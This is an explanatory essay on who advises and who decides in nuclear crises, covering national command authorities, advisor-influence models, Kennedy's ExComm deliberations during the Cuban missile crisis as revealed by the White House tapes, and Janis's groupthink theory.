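# Advisor circles and small-group decisions in nuclear crises

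## Who advises a leader in a nuclear crisis, and who decides?

A nuclear crisis is a confrontation between states in which at least one side has nuclear weapons and might use them. The best-known is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States found Soviet missiles in Cuba and the two governments came close to war. India and Pakistan have gone through several since both tested weapons in 1998, and Russia's leaders have made nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine. Leaders in these crises have rarely acted alone. In 1962, President John F. Kennedy met for days with officials in the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, chaired the Presidium, the Communist Party's top leadership body. Most people in such groups have no power to order anything. They supply facts, options and arguments, and scholars disagree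 about how much this shapes what the leader does.

Much of the disagreement concerns hawks, advisors disposed to favour force, and doves, advisors disposed to favour restraint or bargaining. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2023) describes the two as holding different beliefs about international politics, what adversaries want, whether force works and when it is right. Leaders can be hawks or doves too, and a general need not be a hawk. Hawks tend to be readier to accept escalation, a move to more intense or dangerous conflict, such as from a blockade to air strikes. Both kinds of advisor are limited by the option set, the courses of action that someone puts before the leader, which is always smaller than the full range available.

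### Who may give the order

In the United States the president alone may order the use of nuclear weapons. This power, usually called sole authority, rests more on policy tradition than on statute. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*, it was first put in writing in 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper leaving the decision to the president. The president has no duty to consult anyone first, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) points out, and nobody in the Defense Department, Congress or the courts can lawfully stop the order.

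Under the launch procedure, the president would normally speak to the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the president's main military advisor) and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. But General Mark Milley, then the chairman, told Congress in a 2021 memorandum that he was part of the "chain of communication" and was not in the chain of command for a launch. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for Congress, cites the memorandum and adds that some members of Congress would like the president to consult them when no attack is under way and there is time.

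In Russia, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, under paragraph 20 of the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). The Security Council, a body of senior officials, sets the main lines of nuclear policy and coordinates the agencies that carry out the president's decisions. The Defence Ministry plans and acts through the General Staff. The document does not require the president to consult any of them before deciding.

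On paper, India gives the power to decide to a committee. Its published arrangement dates from January 2003, when the government's Press Information Bureau (2003) announced a Nuclear Command Authority with two councils. The Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, is the only body that can authorise nuclear use. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn listed the ministers for home, finance, external affairs and defence among its members. The Executive Council sits below it under the national security adviser, and the Arms Control Association described it as both advising the authority and carrying out its orders. A 1999 draft doctrine, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *India's Draft Nuclear Doctrine*, instead gave the authority to release weapons to the prime minister personally or a designated successor. The public rules do not specify whether a prime minister today could authorise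 nuclear use against the wishes of the other ministers. They also allow for what the 2003 announcement called alternate chains of command for retaliation, which the Nautilus Institute highlighted in its study of the Indian system.

Pakistan also has a committee, the National Command Authority, whose rules changed in 2026. A 2010 act gives it control of the weapons, under the prime minister. The foreign, defence, interior and finance ministers sit on it with the military chiefs, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *National Command Authority (NCA)*. Members are supposed to decide by consensus or, failing that, by a vote in which each has one vote, but the source for this is Fandom's *National Command Authority (Pakistan)*, a user-edited wiki page and therefore a weak source. The authority's secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, does the daily work. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired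 brigadier who once served there, wrote for the Institute for Security and Technology (2024) that since 2010 the division and the joint services headquarters have had authority, in law and in practice, over all nuclear matters on the prime minister's behalf.

In November 2025 a constitutional amendment in Pakistan abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee and made the army chief also Chief of Defence Forces. The lower house of parliament passed a matching bill on 20 August 2026. The National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026) replaces the chairman with the army chief throughout the 2010 act and gives a seat to a new officer, the Commander of the National Strategic Command. The opposition walked out. The Express Tribune's *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026, amendments to National Command Authority Act* (2026) quoted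 the opposition's leader asking for two or three days to read the bills. Under a companion law, the Gazette of Pakistan's *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* (2026), the army chief is now both the prime minister's principal military advisor and the operational commander of the armed forces.

Observers disagree about how much this changed. Chatham House's *Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) warned that the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, would exercise full command over the Strategic Plans Division. A commentary in Asia Times called the changes organisational housekeeping because the highest constitutional authority is still civilian and the prime minister appoints the new strategic commander. The commentary has a point about the letter of the law, but the prime minister makes that appointment on a recommendation, and the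 commander then reports through the army's chain of command, according to the EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency. Pakistan's civilian leaders may therefore keep the final decision but receive almost all the information and advice behind it from the army.

Clark, Dolan and Jost (2025) argue in *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics* that officials' influence depends on how centralised the decision is and how leaders select the people around them. Formal rules therefore only partly explain who advises a leader and who decides, because a constitution or published doctrine provides information about centralisation but very little about how leaders select those people.

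### From the first report to the order

The fastest nuclear decision a leader could face is whether to launch while enemy missiles are in the air, and the American procedure for it is largely public. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that warning would come through the command and communications network, which by some estimates has about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The president would join an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders, who would assess the attack and explain the options. An aide who is always near the president carries a satchel that reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president could pick one or, if time allowed, ask Strategic Command for an alternative, then prove their identity with codes from a card and give the order. Missiles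 from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines close to the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts think the mechanical steps would leave the president less than ten minutes to listen and choose.

Most crisis decisions, such as whether to blockade, whether to raise an alert, or how to answer a letter, are smaller and slower than a decision to launch nuclear weapons. In the Cuban missile crisis, ExComm argued for most of a week before Kennedy announced his first move. Both kinds of decision involve the same steps, and advisors influence each step differently.

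Before a leader decides, other people choose what information to collect, which reports are solid enough to send up, and how soon to send them. Staff then interpret the reports, and much depends on their interpretation. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine makes "reliable data" on a missile launch one of the conditions for nuclear use, and a conventional attack can qualify if it creates a "critical threat" to sovereignty. A president can hardly judge the reliability of radar data without help, so an officer who calls a track "probable" has already influenced the decision.

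American critics of prompt launch note that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that a president who had acted on one within half an hour would have started a nuclear war. The defenders' reply depends on the quality of the president's advisors. They argue, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary, that the president can always wait, and that a president and advisors would be unlikely to read ambiguous signals as an all-out attack.

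The people who draft the options also influence the decision. In the ten-minute case, planners wrote the options long before and are probably not on the line, so the people with the most effect on the choice may never speak to the person making it. In a slower crisis, officials draft options during the debate, and one of them can drop an option, attach a pessimistic estimate to it, or describe it so vaguely that nobody takes it up. Peacetime drafting matters too. Liang and Mutalov (2024) reported in *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy* that before Russia revised its nuclear policy in 2024, Putin presented the Security Council with changes from a yearlong analysis by a group drawn from several ministries. That work helped determine what Russia's leaders would later treat as a reason for nuclear use.

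The advisors then argue, if the leader includes them. They can do less when the leader is making the choice, but they can still ask for an hour's delay or check that the leader has understood. Milley described part of the chairman's job as making sure the president was "fully informed".

Last, officers carry out the order. Even a leader with sole authority to decide depends on many other people to act. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, has written that the military must follow orders that are legal and come from competent authority. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Even a modest order such as "stop that ship" leaves somebody to decide how close to sail and when to fire. Reports of what happens at sea then start the process again.

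### Arguing, setting the options, carrying out the order

These stages give an advisor roughly three kinds of influence. Suppose a leader is leaning towards an air strike. An advisor can persuade the leader to blockade instead. An advisor can also keep the blockade out of the briefing papers, which influences the choice without any argument because the leader then compares an air strike only with doing nothing. If the leader does choose the blockade, the officer who runs it can make it gentle or provocative, in ways the leader may not expect.

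Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Advisors*, use a slightly different list: counsel, control of the agenda, and political pressure. The first two match arguing and setting the options. Political pressure, such as a threat to resign in public, works through the leader's fear of political damage at home, so it is perhaps best seen as a rough way of arguing. The list leaves out execution, which makes sense for a theory of how leaders choose but seems a mistake for nuclear weapons, since a small act by a ship or a missile crew can commit a government to more than the leader intended. Jost and colleagues also stress that leaders push back by designing the process through which advice reaches them.

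Countries distribute these kinds of influence differently. In the American launch procedure, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs advises and explains but does not command, while Strategic Command prepares alternatives and carries out the order. India's Executive Council advises and carries out decisions. Pakistan's new laws combine the most roles in one person. The army chief is the prime minister's first military advisor, has a seat on the authority that decides, and commands the forces that would act. If Chatham House is right about the Strategic Plans Division, he also commands the staff that manage the arsenal.

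### How individual views become a group decision

Can an outsider who knows the leanings of a leader's advisors predict what the group will decide? Jost and colleagues sort scholars' answers into three models.

In the emergence model, the group's decision cannot be traced to the dispositions of its members. People hold this view for different reasons. Realists, who explain what states do by the balance of power between them, think the situation constrains a government so tightly that it hardly matters who is in the room. On their version, replacing a dove with a hawk changes nothing. Other theorists think individuals do matter but combine in ways too complex to predict, or that a group has properties its members lack. On these versions, the same replacement might change a lot, in a direction nobody could have foreseen.

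In the simpler leader model, decisions follow the leader's disposition because the leader has the last word and chooses who else speaks. Lyndon Johnson shut his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, out of the discussions on Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalation. A leader can also keep a token dissenter in the discussions to make a settled matter look like a debate. Leaders may also trust their existing beliefs over any briefing and listen to advice mainly when they already agree with it.

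Jost and colleagues defend the advisor model, arguing that leaders need help because foreign policy is hard and uncertain. Advisors bring fairly stable views about force, and those views colour the information they share and the policies they recommend. If hawks do most of the talking, the leader hears more reasons for force and becomes more likely to use it, even when the leader's own disposition stays the same. Jost and colleagues also argue against an older theory, that advisors speak for their departments and "where they stand depends on where they sit". In the advisor model, it matters who the defence secretary is.

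The leader and advisor models are hard to tell apart from outside. A hawkish president who appoints hawkish advisors and then uses force fits both. To separate the models, a researcher needs cases where the leader and the advisors have different leanings, and a record of who said what.

### Why the evidence is thin

Records of how leaders and their advisors make decisions in nuclear crises are scarce, partly because there have been few such crises. No leader has ever used nuclear weapons against another nuclear-armed state, so researchers study either hypothetical cases or the steps leaders took in real crises before reaching that decision. Researchers also cannot easily bring heads of government and their advisors into a laboratory.

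Secrecy further limits the evidence. In *The Finger on the Button*, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) compared who may order nuclear use in each nuclear-armed state, and reported that almost nothing had been published on the subject since a 1975 report to the US House of Representatives. When India announced its command structure in 2003, the Arms Control Association could not tell whether it was new or had existed in secret for some time. In a Nautilus Institute paper on whether one person or a group should decide, the historian Alex Wellerstein found little systematic analysis of the proposals and took nearly all his examples from the United States, partly because other countries disclose so little. American archives are richer, and Jost and colleagues used records of 2,685 meetings between presidents and advisors, but those records end in 1988. Most general findings about advisors are therefore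 based on Americans during the Cold War.

Minutes also have gaps. They record arguments fairly well, but they omit options that nobody raised, and any record of what a ship's captain did after receiving an order will be in another archive, if it exists. These gaps probably make persuasion look more important than it was.

Where there are no minutes, historians have often had to rely on memoirs. The people who wrote them had reputations to protect, knew how the crisis had ended, and could be fairly sure that nobody would check their accounts. Kennedy, however, secretly taped many of ExComm's meetings, and the recordings do not always match what participants later wrote.

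## What do the White House tapes show about the Cuban missile crisis?

Kennedy's recordings of ExComm run to more than twenty hours. The public learned in 1973 that he had taped his advisors, but historians could hear most of the crisis meetings only from the late 1990s. Until then, as the sociologist David Gibson pointed out in *Minutes of History* (2022), even the best-known scholarly book on the crisis relied on memoirs by Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, and Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter. The tapes can be used to test the leader and advisor models because Kennedy and his advisors ended up wanting different things.

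Steyer and Laroche's *Book review* (2013) of Gibson's *Talk at the Brink* traces ExComm to the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Kennedy wanted a group that would question experts and not simply agree with him. The regulars were Secretary of State Dean Rusk and his under secretary George Ball, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon, CIA director John McCone, General Maxwell Taylor of the Joint Chiefs, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, Sorensen, Robert Kennedy, and Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow. Others attended less regularly. The Miller Center's *Executive Committee Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) lists eighteen people at one session on 27 October, and the center's page for another session that day lists twelve.

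### From an air strike to a blockade

On the morning of 16 October, fifteen men met in the Cabinet Room to look at photographs a U-2 had taken two days earlier. Sheldon Stern, a former Kennedy Library historian and the first person outside ExComm to hear the tapes, describes the meeting in *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 1)* (History News Network). Intelligence officers said the missiles in Cuba were not ready to fire but could not say when they would be. Taylor admitted that bombing would not destroy all of them. McNamara said any air strike had to come before the missiles were operational, because the Soviets might launch the survivors at the East Coast, and by this reasoning an attack became more dangerous with every day of discussion.

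Kennedy at first believed he would have to order an air strike, according to the historian Mark White, who traced the advisors' positions day by day from transcripts and minutes. Few people in the room thought the missiles mattered much militarily. *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis* (Schwarz, 2013) quotes Bundy asking how much they changed the strategic balance, and McNamara answering "Not at all." McNamara called them a domestic political problem. Kennedy had publicly promised not to allow such missiles in Cuba, and he told the group he should have said he didn't care.

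The group therefore assumed from the start that the missiles had to go, which narrowed the options before the argument began. Schwarz thinks the obvious course was to offer Khrushchev a private trade before announcing anything, exchanging the fifteen similar American missiles in Turkey, called Jupiters, for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy wondered aloud about a trade on the third day, but according to the journalist Fred Kaplan, in WNYC's *Missile Crisis Memories* (2012), nobody took him up on it. Apparently even a president's idea can drop out of the discussion if no one else in the group wants it.

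McNamara introduced the idea of a blockade on the first day. Robert Kennedy wanted an invasion. He argued that Khrushchev could send more missiles after an air strike, and he wondered whether the United States could stage a pretext, such as sinking a ship. Ball compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor, but at this point he worried mostly about consequences. He said that bombing the missiles would be the beginning and not the end.

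Two days later the comparison had become a moral one. Robert Kennedy told the president that Ball had "a hell of a good point" about what kind of country the United States was, and Ball spoke of carrying the mark of Cain. By then, much of the case for the blockade was coming from Thompson and McNamara. On 19 October the president heard the Joint Chiefs press for an attack and then left to campaign in the Midwest. ExComm met without him, and Bundy, McCone and the former secretary of state Dean Acheson argued for an air strike. Robert Kennedy gave his most forceful speech against one, saying that a sneak attack was not in the American tradition and would kill thousands of Cubans.

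Robert Kennedy's support was less firm than the speech suggests. On 20 October he favoured a blockade, a short wait, and then an air strike if the Soviets kept building. On 21 October he wanted to start the blockade and "play for the breaks". The president announced the blockade on television the next evening, calling it a "quarantine" because a blockade was legally an act of war.

White gives the Pearl Harbor argument a good deal of credit for this change. Stern, in his work on the tapes, denies that it was one of the main themes of the first week. The argument clearly influenced Robert Kennedy, who said so at the time and named Ball as the source. Its effect on the president is harder to establish, because he also had practical reasons to hesitate. He knew that the bombing would miss some missiles, and a blockade let him delay the decision to attack. Still, the first week fits the advisor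 model fairly well. The president started out leaning towards an air strike, listened to his advisors for several days, and chose an alternative that one of them had suggested.

### Two letters and one shot-down plane

A private letter from Khrushchev arrived on the evening of 26 October, offering to remove the missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The next morning Moscow broadcast a second message, which also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. ExComm had to decide which offer to answer.

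Nearly everyone wanted to answer Khrushchev's first, private letter. White went through the transcript of the morning meeting and found that several advisers had taken this position before Robert Kennedy spoke. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, wanted to discuss only Cuba for the time being. Bundy wanted to reply to the previous night's proposals, and Sorensen said practically everyone preferred the private letter. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, contacted the president from New York and suggested a statement that left out the Jupiter missiles.

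The president disagreed. He thought Khrushchev could hardly go back to the first offer after making the second in public. He also told the group that the second offer would look like "a very fair trade" to "any other rational man". His advisors answered that giving up the Jupiters under pressure would wreck NATO and ruin American credibility. Kennedy replied that if they refused the trade, within a day or so he might have to order 500 bombing sorties, and possibly an invasion, "all because we wouldn't take missiles out of Turkey". He predicted that the allies' courage would fade once the fighting started.

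Most of the advisors wanted to try a diplomatic reply to Khrushchev's first letter, so Kaplan goes too far in concluding that everybody except Kennedy wanted to bomb. But Kennedy was close to alone in wanting to take the trade, and the leader model fits this day much better than the advisor model. If he had adopted his group's majority view, he would have refused Khrushchev's public terms and offered nothing in their place.

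During the day a Soviet missile crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed the pilot. In the afternoon McNamara reported ground fire at other reconnaissance planes and one plane overdue, according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962). Kennedy did not order an immediate reprisal. According to the same record, he added to the draft reply an offer to discuss Khrushchev's public proposals. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) shows that at the nine o'clock meeting he approved the call-up of 24 air reserve squadrons with 14,000 personnel. Although he preferred a trade, he also said that if the Cubans or Soviets fired on American planes the next day, the United States should bomb the anti-aircraft missile sites once he knew how the UN secretary-general's talks with the Russians had gone.

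*Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (Kennedy, 1962) went to Moscow at 8:05 p.m. as the formal reply. It welcomed Khrushchev's letter of 26 October and asked first for work on the missile bases to stop. The plan to accept the offer Kennedy's advisors liked and pass over the other was later called the Trollope ploy, after a plot device in an Anthony Trollope novel. Kennedy agreed to it without much enthusiasm, and he had already made another arrangement by the time the telegram left.

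### The evening meeting and the promise about Turkey

Before his brother met the Soviet ambassador that evening, Kennedy spoke privately for about twenty minutes with seven ExComm members he had chosen. Stern describes the meeting in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis and the Trollope Ploy Myth*. Rusk saw that Kennedy was determined to give up the Jupiters and suggested requiring the Soviets to keep the arrangement secret. Kennedy accepted this condition and the others went along, some reluctantly. Most of ExComm, including Vice President Lyndon Johnson, never heard about the deal.

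Kennedy overcame the majority by changing who was in the meeting. Rusk could not talk him out of the trade, but his proposal to keep it secret weakened the objections about NATO. A public trade would have removed the same missiles, but the people Kennedy had gathered would accept only a secret one.

Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, at the Justice Department at a quarter to eight, and each man wrote an account of the meeting. In *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin*, dated three days later, Robert Kennedy (1962) reported telling Dobrynin that there could be "no quid pro quo" over Turkey and that the decision belonged to NATO. He then wrote that he had told Dobrynin the matter could be resolved satisfactorily after four or five months, but someone crossed that passage out by hand.

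The ambassador's version, sent to Moscow that night, is more generous. Dobrynin (1962), in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, reported that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty about Turkey and was ready to come to an agreement, but needed four to five months and could say nothing in public. Robert Kennedy added that only two or three people in Washington knew besides him and his brother, though more people than that had just discussed it.

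Dobrynin's version is probably closer to what Robert Kennedy said, since the deleted passage in the American memorandum gives the same number of months. On 30 October, Dobrynin reported that Robert Kennedy had confirmed an "understanding" on the missiles in Turkey (*Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin*, 1962). That day Robert Kennedy also handed back a letter from Khrushchev that put the trade in writing, explaining that such a document could do irreparable harm to his political career. He dated his own memorandum to Rusk the same day, so he was writing it while trying to avoid a written record of the deal. The historian Barton Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls the deal a hedged promise, which seems fair, since Dobrynin's cable also has the president asking for further private exchanges. The United States took the Jupiters out of service in April 1963, and according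 to the National Security Archive (2023), Air Force leaders did not know why.

Kennedy may have had a further concession in reserve. In 1987 Rusk disclosed that he and the president had prepared a fallback through the United Nations. Andrew Cordier, a former UN official, would approach the secretary-general, U Thant, who could then propose the trade himself, so that Kennedy would be accepting a UN appeal rather than a Soviet demand. The Los Angeles Times' *Would Have Made ’62 Swap With Khrushchev, Rusk Says* (1987) reported Rusk as saying that only he, Kennedy and Cordier knew of the plan, and by then the other two were dead. The story fits what Kennedy said on tape about the trade, but it is one man's memory after 25 years, and having the plan does not prove that Kennedy would have used it. Bernstein found no documents that settle what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had refused.

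Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he would withdraw the missiles. The American Interest's *The Dangers of Back Channels* (2017) argues that Dobrynin's cable reinforced a decision Moscow had already made. Within hours Kennedy telephoned the three living former presidents and told them that Khrushchev had dropped the demand about Turkey. He also encouraged two friendly journalists to write an inside account, as the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* describes. Stevenson, who had suggested a trade during the first week, ended up looking like an appeaser. Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) treats this as part of the harm done by keeping the deal secret. Sorensen eventually admitted to Kaplan that after the president's death the small group had pledged never to reveal the deal.

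### Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days*

For decades most readers learned about ExComm from *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, which Sorensen completed and which came out in 1969. In the book, Robert Kennedy leads the supporters of the blockade from early on and then proposes the reply that ends the crisis. Stern compared the book with the recordings claim by claim in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings* and called the book largely fictional.

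Some of the contradictions between Robert Kennedy's memoir and the tapes are plain. Kennedy wrote that he suggested ignoring the second letter, but several colleagues had already said much the same on tape. He wrote that the president had ordered the Jupiters out of Turkey some time before the crisis, but there was no such order. He also claimed that his brother stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak freely, when the president missed sessions only to campaign outside Washington. The memoir says the advisors spent more time on the moral question than on any other subject in the first five days, which the tapes do not support.

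The tapes also differ from other accounts of what Robert Kennedy wanted. On 16 October he told the president that bombing would kill "an awful lot of people", and a biographer who found those words in his papers took them as proof that he was a dove. The tape shows that he was arguing for an invasion instead, on the grounds that it would at least justify the deaths. On 25 October, with the blockade in place, he suggested that bombing a missile base might be better than a confrontation at sea. His last recorded words in the crisis included "I'd like to take Cuba back. That would be nice."

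Stern sometimes overstates this. In his exchange with the historian Matthew Hayes, he wrote that Robert Kennedy accepted the blockade only after the president announced it. The written records that White used show Robert Kennedy arguing for it on 19 October and supporting it, with conditions, on the next two days. In *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis*, Stern acknowledged that Robert Kennedy backed away from force in one case, the Pearl Harbor argument. Stern also describes McNamara as a persistent hawk, while White says he proposed the blockade and often led its supporters. Both descriptions are partly right, because McNamara wanted a blockade on Thursday and a bombing raid the next week.

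Hayes (2019), *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, makes the best case that Robert Kennedy had a larger role, defending the old description of him as the president's "indispensable partner". Hayes also set out the argument for general readers in Scientific American's *RFK's Secret Role in the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He concedes that Robert Kennedy invented neither the blockade nor the reply to the first letter, but credits him with getting things done. Robert Kennedy's files hold 3,584 documents that he reviewed over the period. He met other advisors alone and reported back to his brother, and on one tape the president whispers a question for him to put to the head of the CIA. On 27 October, when the meeting was making no progress, he took Sorensen into another room to draft the reply. Hayes reads the early talk of invasion as a way of keeping every alternative open.

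Stern persuasively answers Hayes's suggestion that Robert Kennedy was merely testing options. He listened to the passage again and heard Kennedy scoffing at anything short of invasion, and Kennedy would have had little reason to propose staging an incident if he was only testing options. Stern adds that in November Robert Kennedy persuaded the president to withhold a formal promise not to invade Cuba. The tapes are a poor test of Hayes's other points because much of what he describes happened outside the meetings. Dobrynin's cable gives Hayes some support, since it records Robert Kennedy saying that he now spent almost all his time with the president, but nobody recorded what the brothers said to each other in private. Robert Kennedy was probably more important as a messenger and organiser than Stern's list of errors suggests, but there is no good evidence that he was the source of the restraint.

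### How some dangers dropped out of the talk

Gibson instead used the same recordings to study how the group came to accept one option when every option had looked bad on 16 October. He selected about five of the twenty hours of tape, covering three decisions, and retranscribed them using the methods of conversation analysis, which tracks pauses, interruptions and the order in which people speak.

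His method starts from ordinary rules of conversation. People mostly speak one at a time, and a remark has to connect with what someone has just said. An advisor who wants to warn of a danger therefore needs an opening, and the group develops the warning only if the next speaker takes it up. These rules especially affect talk about the future, because nobody can check it against a record, and a small change early in the story the group is telling can lead to a different ending.

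The blockade could stop new weapons from arriving but did nothing about the missiles already in Cuba. If Khrushchev kept working on them, the United States might later have to attack missiles that were ready to fire, a situation McNamara had warned about on the first day. Gibson (2011), in *Avoiding catastrophe*, argues that Kennedy could choose the blockade because this danger faded from the conversation. He calls this process suppression, and nobody needed to plan it. Speakers left the danger out, put it vaguely, or stopped or were interrupted before they reached it. When someone did raise it, the next speaker might respond to another part of the remark. The group discussed each option many times, almost as if for the first time, and eventually arrived at an account of the blockade that did not end in nuclear war.

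The second decision was which ships to stop. The members had trouble explaining how stopping any particular ship would get the missiles out, so they kept finding reasons to wait while the ships reached the blockade line. Gibson thinks Kennedy's letting some of them pass was closer to indecision, ended by events, than to the deliberate restraint historians have often described. The third decision was how to answer the two letters. Most advisors avoided confronting the president, and both views remained under discussion. Kennedy then answered the first letter officially and the second in secret.

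Gibson's account is a version of the emergence model, since a list of the members' leanings would not have predicted which danger went unmentioned. Steyer and Laroche draw out his more surprising suggestion that these lapses may have helped. If the group had kept every risk of every option in view, it might have been unable to choose, or might have gone back to favoring bombing. This departs from Irving Janis's better-known view of ExComm as an exemplary case of open debate.

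Gibson's argument warrants caution because silence is hard to interpret. People often stop mentioning a danger because everyone already knows about it. On 20 October, Robert Kennedy openly proposed a later air strike, so the group had not forgotten that one might follow. Gibson's narrower point is that the group stopped discussing the risk of striking operational missiles. The recordings support this better than they support the claim that President Kennedy's choice depended on that omission, because they don't reveal his unspoken thoughts.

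### What the tapes miss

The tapes do not cover the whole crisis. Kennedy was away on 17 October and from 19 to 20 October, when the blockade was gaining support, so historians depend on notes and minutes for those days. Even when he was present, he could start recording late or switch the machine off. Only about 19 minutes survive from the late-afternoon meeting of 25 October.

Gibson measured how much written minutes leave out by comparing them with recordings of the same meetings. Bromley Smith, who took the official minutes and did not know about the recorder, wrote down about 24 words for every 100 spoken. Bundy and McCone, who kept their own notes of another meeting, wrote down six to eight. The omissions also favored one side of a debate on 25 October, when the group argued over whether to stop the *Völkerfreundschaft*, an East German passenger ship with some 1,500 people aboard. Several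 advisors saw reasons to stop it, but Smith's minutes omit every argument for doing so. A historian with only the minutes would think the group had been much more united than it was, and minutes of untaped meetings may be misleading in the same way.

Listeners cannot always tell what was said on the tapes, or by whom. People mumbled and talked over each other, and when Bundy, who had been in the room, transcribed the 27 October meetings in 1985, he could not identify every voice. Stern showed that the first full published transcripts, from 1997, had serious errors, and their editors later accepted that an improved 2001 edition had replaced them. White's study quotes the 1997 version, so his exact quotations deserve some care. His main findings concern who raised an idea first, which a misheard phrase is unlikely to change.

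Kennedy also knew he was recording, while most of the people he was talking to did not, so he could have been speaking for posterity. This seems unlikely on 27 October, because his argument for a trade would have hurt him badly if it had come out, and he spent the next day denying that he had made a trade. His control over when the recorder ran is a bigger problem. The meeting at which he settled the terms of the Turkey offer is missing from the tapes, and Stern could not determine whether he forgot to turn the recorder on or chose not to.

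## Did Kennedy's group escape groupthink?

The psychologist Irving Janis made ExComm a standard example of a group that argues well, long before historians could listen to recordings of its meetings. He wanted to explain why much the same advisors had approved the Bay of Pigs invasion and then handled the missile crisis successfully eighteen months later. They were too able for stupidity to explain the first decision. Janis concluded in *Groupthink* that members of a close group can want agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically.

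Janis thought that people in a close group avoid conflict because they have absorbed the group's loyalties, and that they come to believe whatever the leader or the majority proposes is sound. He thought they worry less than others about the consequences of objecting, so groupthink in this sense is different from fear of the boss.

### The theory and the Bay of Pigs

Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, list the conditions for groupthink that Janis eventually settled on. The group must be cohesive, but cohesion alone is not enough. Groupthink becomes more likely if the group is cut off from outsiders, if its leader pushes a favourite solution, if it has no methodical way of working through a problem, or if its members share a background and an ideology. Stress also increases the risk, especially when members face an outside threat and see little hope of improving on the leader's plan.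 So does low confidence caused by a recent failure or a moral dilemma.

Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members think the group can hardly fail, and they take its morality for granted. They explain away warnings and dismiss the enemy as evil, weak or stupid. They pressure anyone who doubts the plan, keep quiet about their own doubts, and read silence as agreement. Some become what Janis called mindguards, who keep unwelcome information from the leader.

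Janis drew many of his examples of groupthink from the Bay of Pigs. Kennedy's advisors never questioned the CIA's assumption that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force in a surprise attack. Kennedy asked more sceptical questions than anyone, but he let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt immediately and did not ask whether others shared it. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, objected strongly in a memorandum but then said little in the meetings. When Kennedy went round the table for votes, he did not call on Schlesinger. Robert Kennedy took Schlesinger aside at a party and told him, "Don't push it any further." Rusk never passed on the objections of three officials outside the group.

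According to Janis, a group affected by groupthink considers only a few courses of action, often two. It does not reconsider its first choice when new risks appear, or look for ways to make rejected options workable. It seldom consults experts, and it makes no plans for setbacks.

Janis proposed nine remedies. The leader should invite criticism, including of his or her own views, and should start without stating a preference. Several outside groups should work on the same problem, and the main group should sometimes split up and then meet again to argue out the differences. Members should get reactions to the group's thinking from trusted colleagues in their own departments. Outside experts should attend and challenge the members' views, and someone should play devil's advocate at each meeting. The group should spend a long session on the rival's warning signals and intentions. Before committing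 itself, it should hold a "second-chance" meeting to air any remaining doubts.

Janis took many of these remedies from what he believed ExComm had done, and from the officials who designed the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe after the Second World War. ExComm's success therefore cannot count as a test of the remedies.

### The 1962 procedures and the tapes

In his 1972 book *Victims of Groupthink*, Janis credited Kennedy with changing how his advisors worked. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak freely, divided the group into smaller ones, brought in outside experts, and had Robert Kennedy and Sorensen challenge what the others proposed. In *Book reviews of Essence of Decision*, written for intelligence officers, Ermarth noted that the group also let members reopen decisions, although this was tiring. He thought Janis was weaker on why groupthink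 sometimes fails to appear, and highlighted Janis's almost passing remark that the threat of nuclear war might have been part of the reason.

Later evidence weakens several of these claims. The president missed meetings because he was campaigning. His absence may still have helped his advisors speak freely, but they also contradicted him in person on 27 October, so they hardly needed him to be away. On the tapes, Robert Kennedy seems to be arguing for his own views when he calls for force. Acheson, the most eminent of the outsiders, broadened the debate, as Janis would have wished, but he argued for an air strike, which might have led to war.

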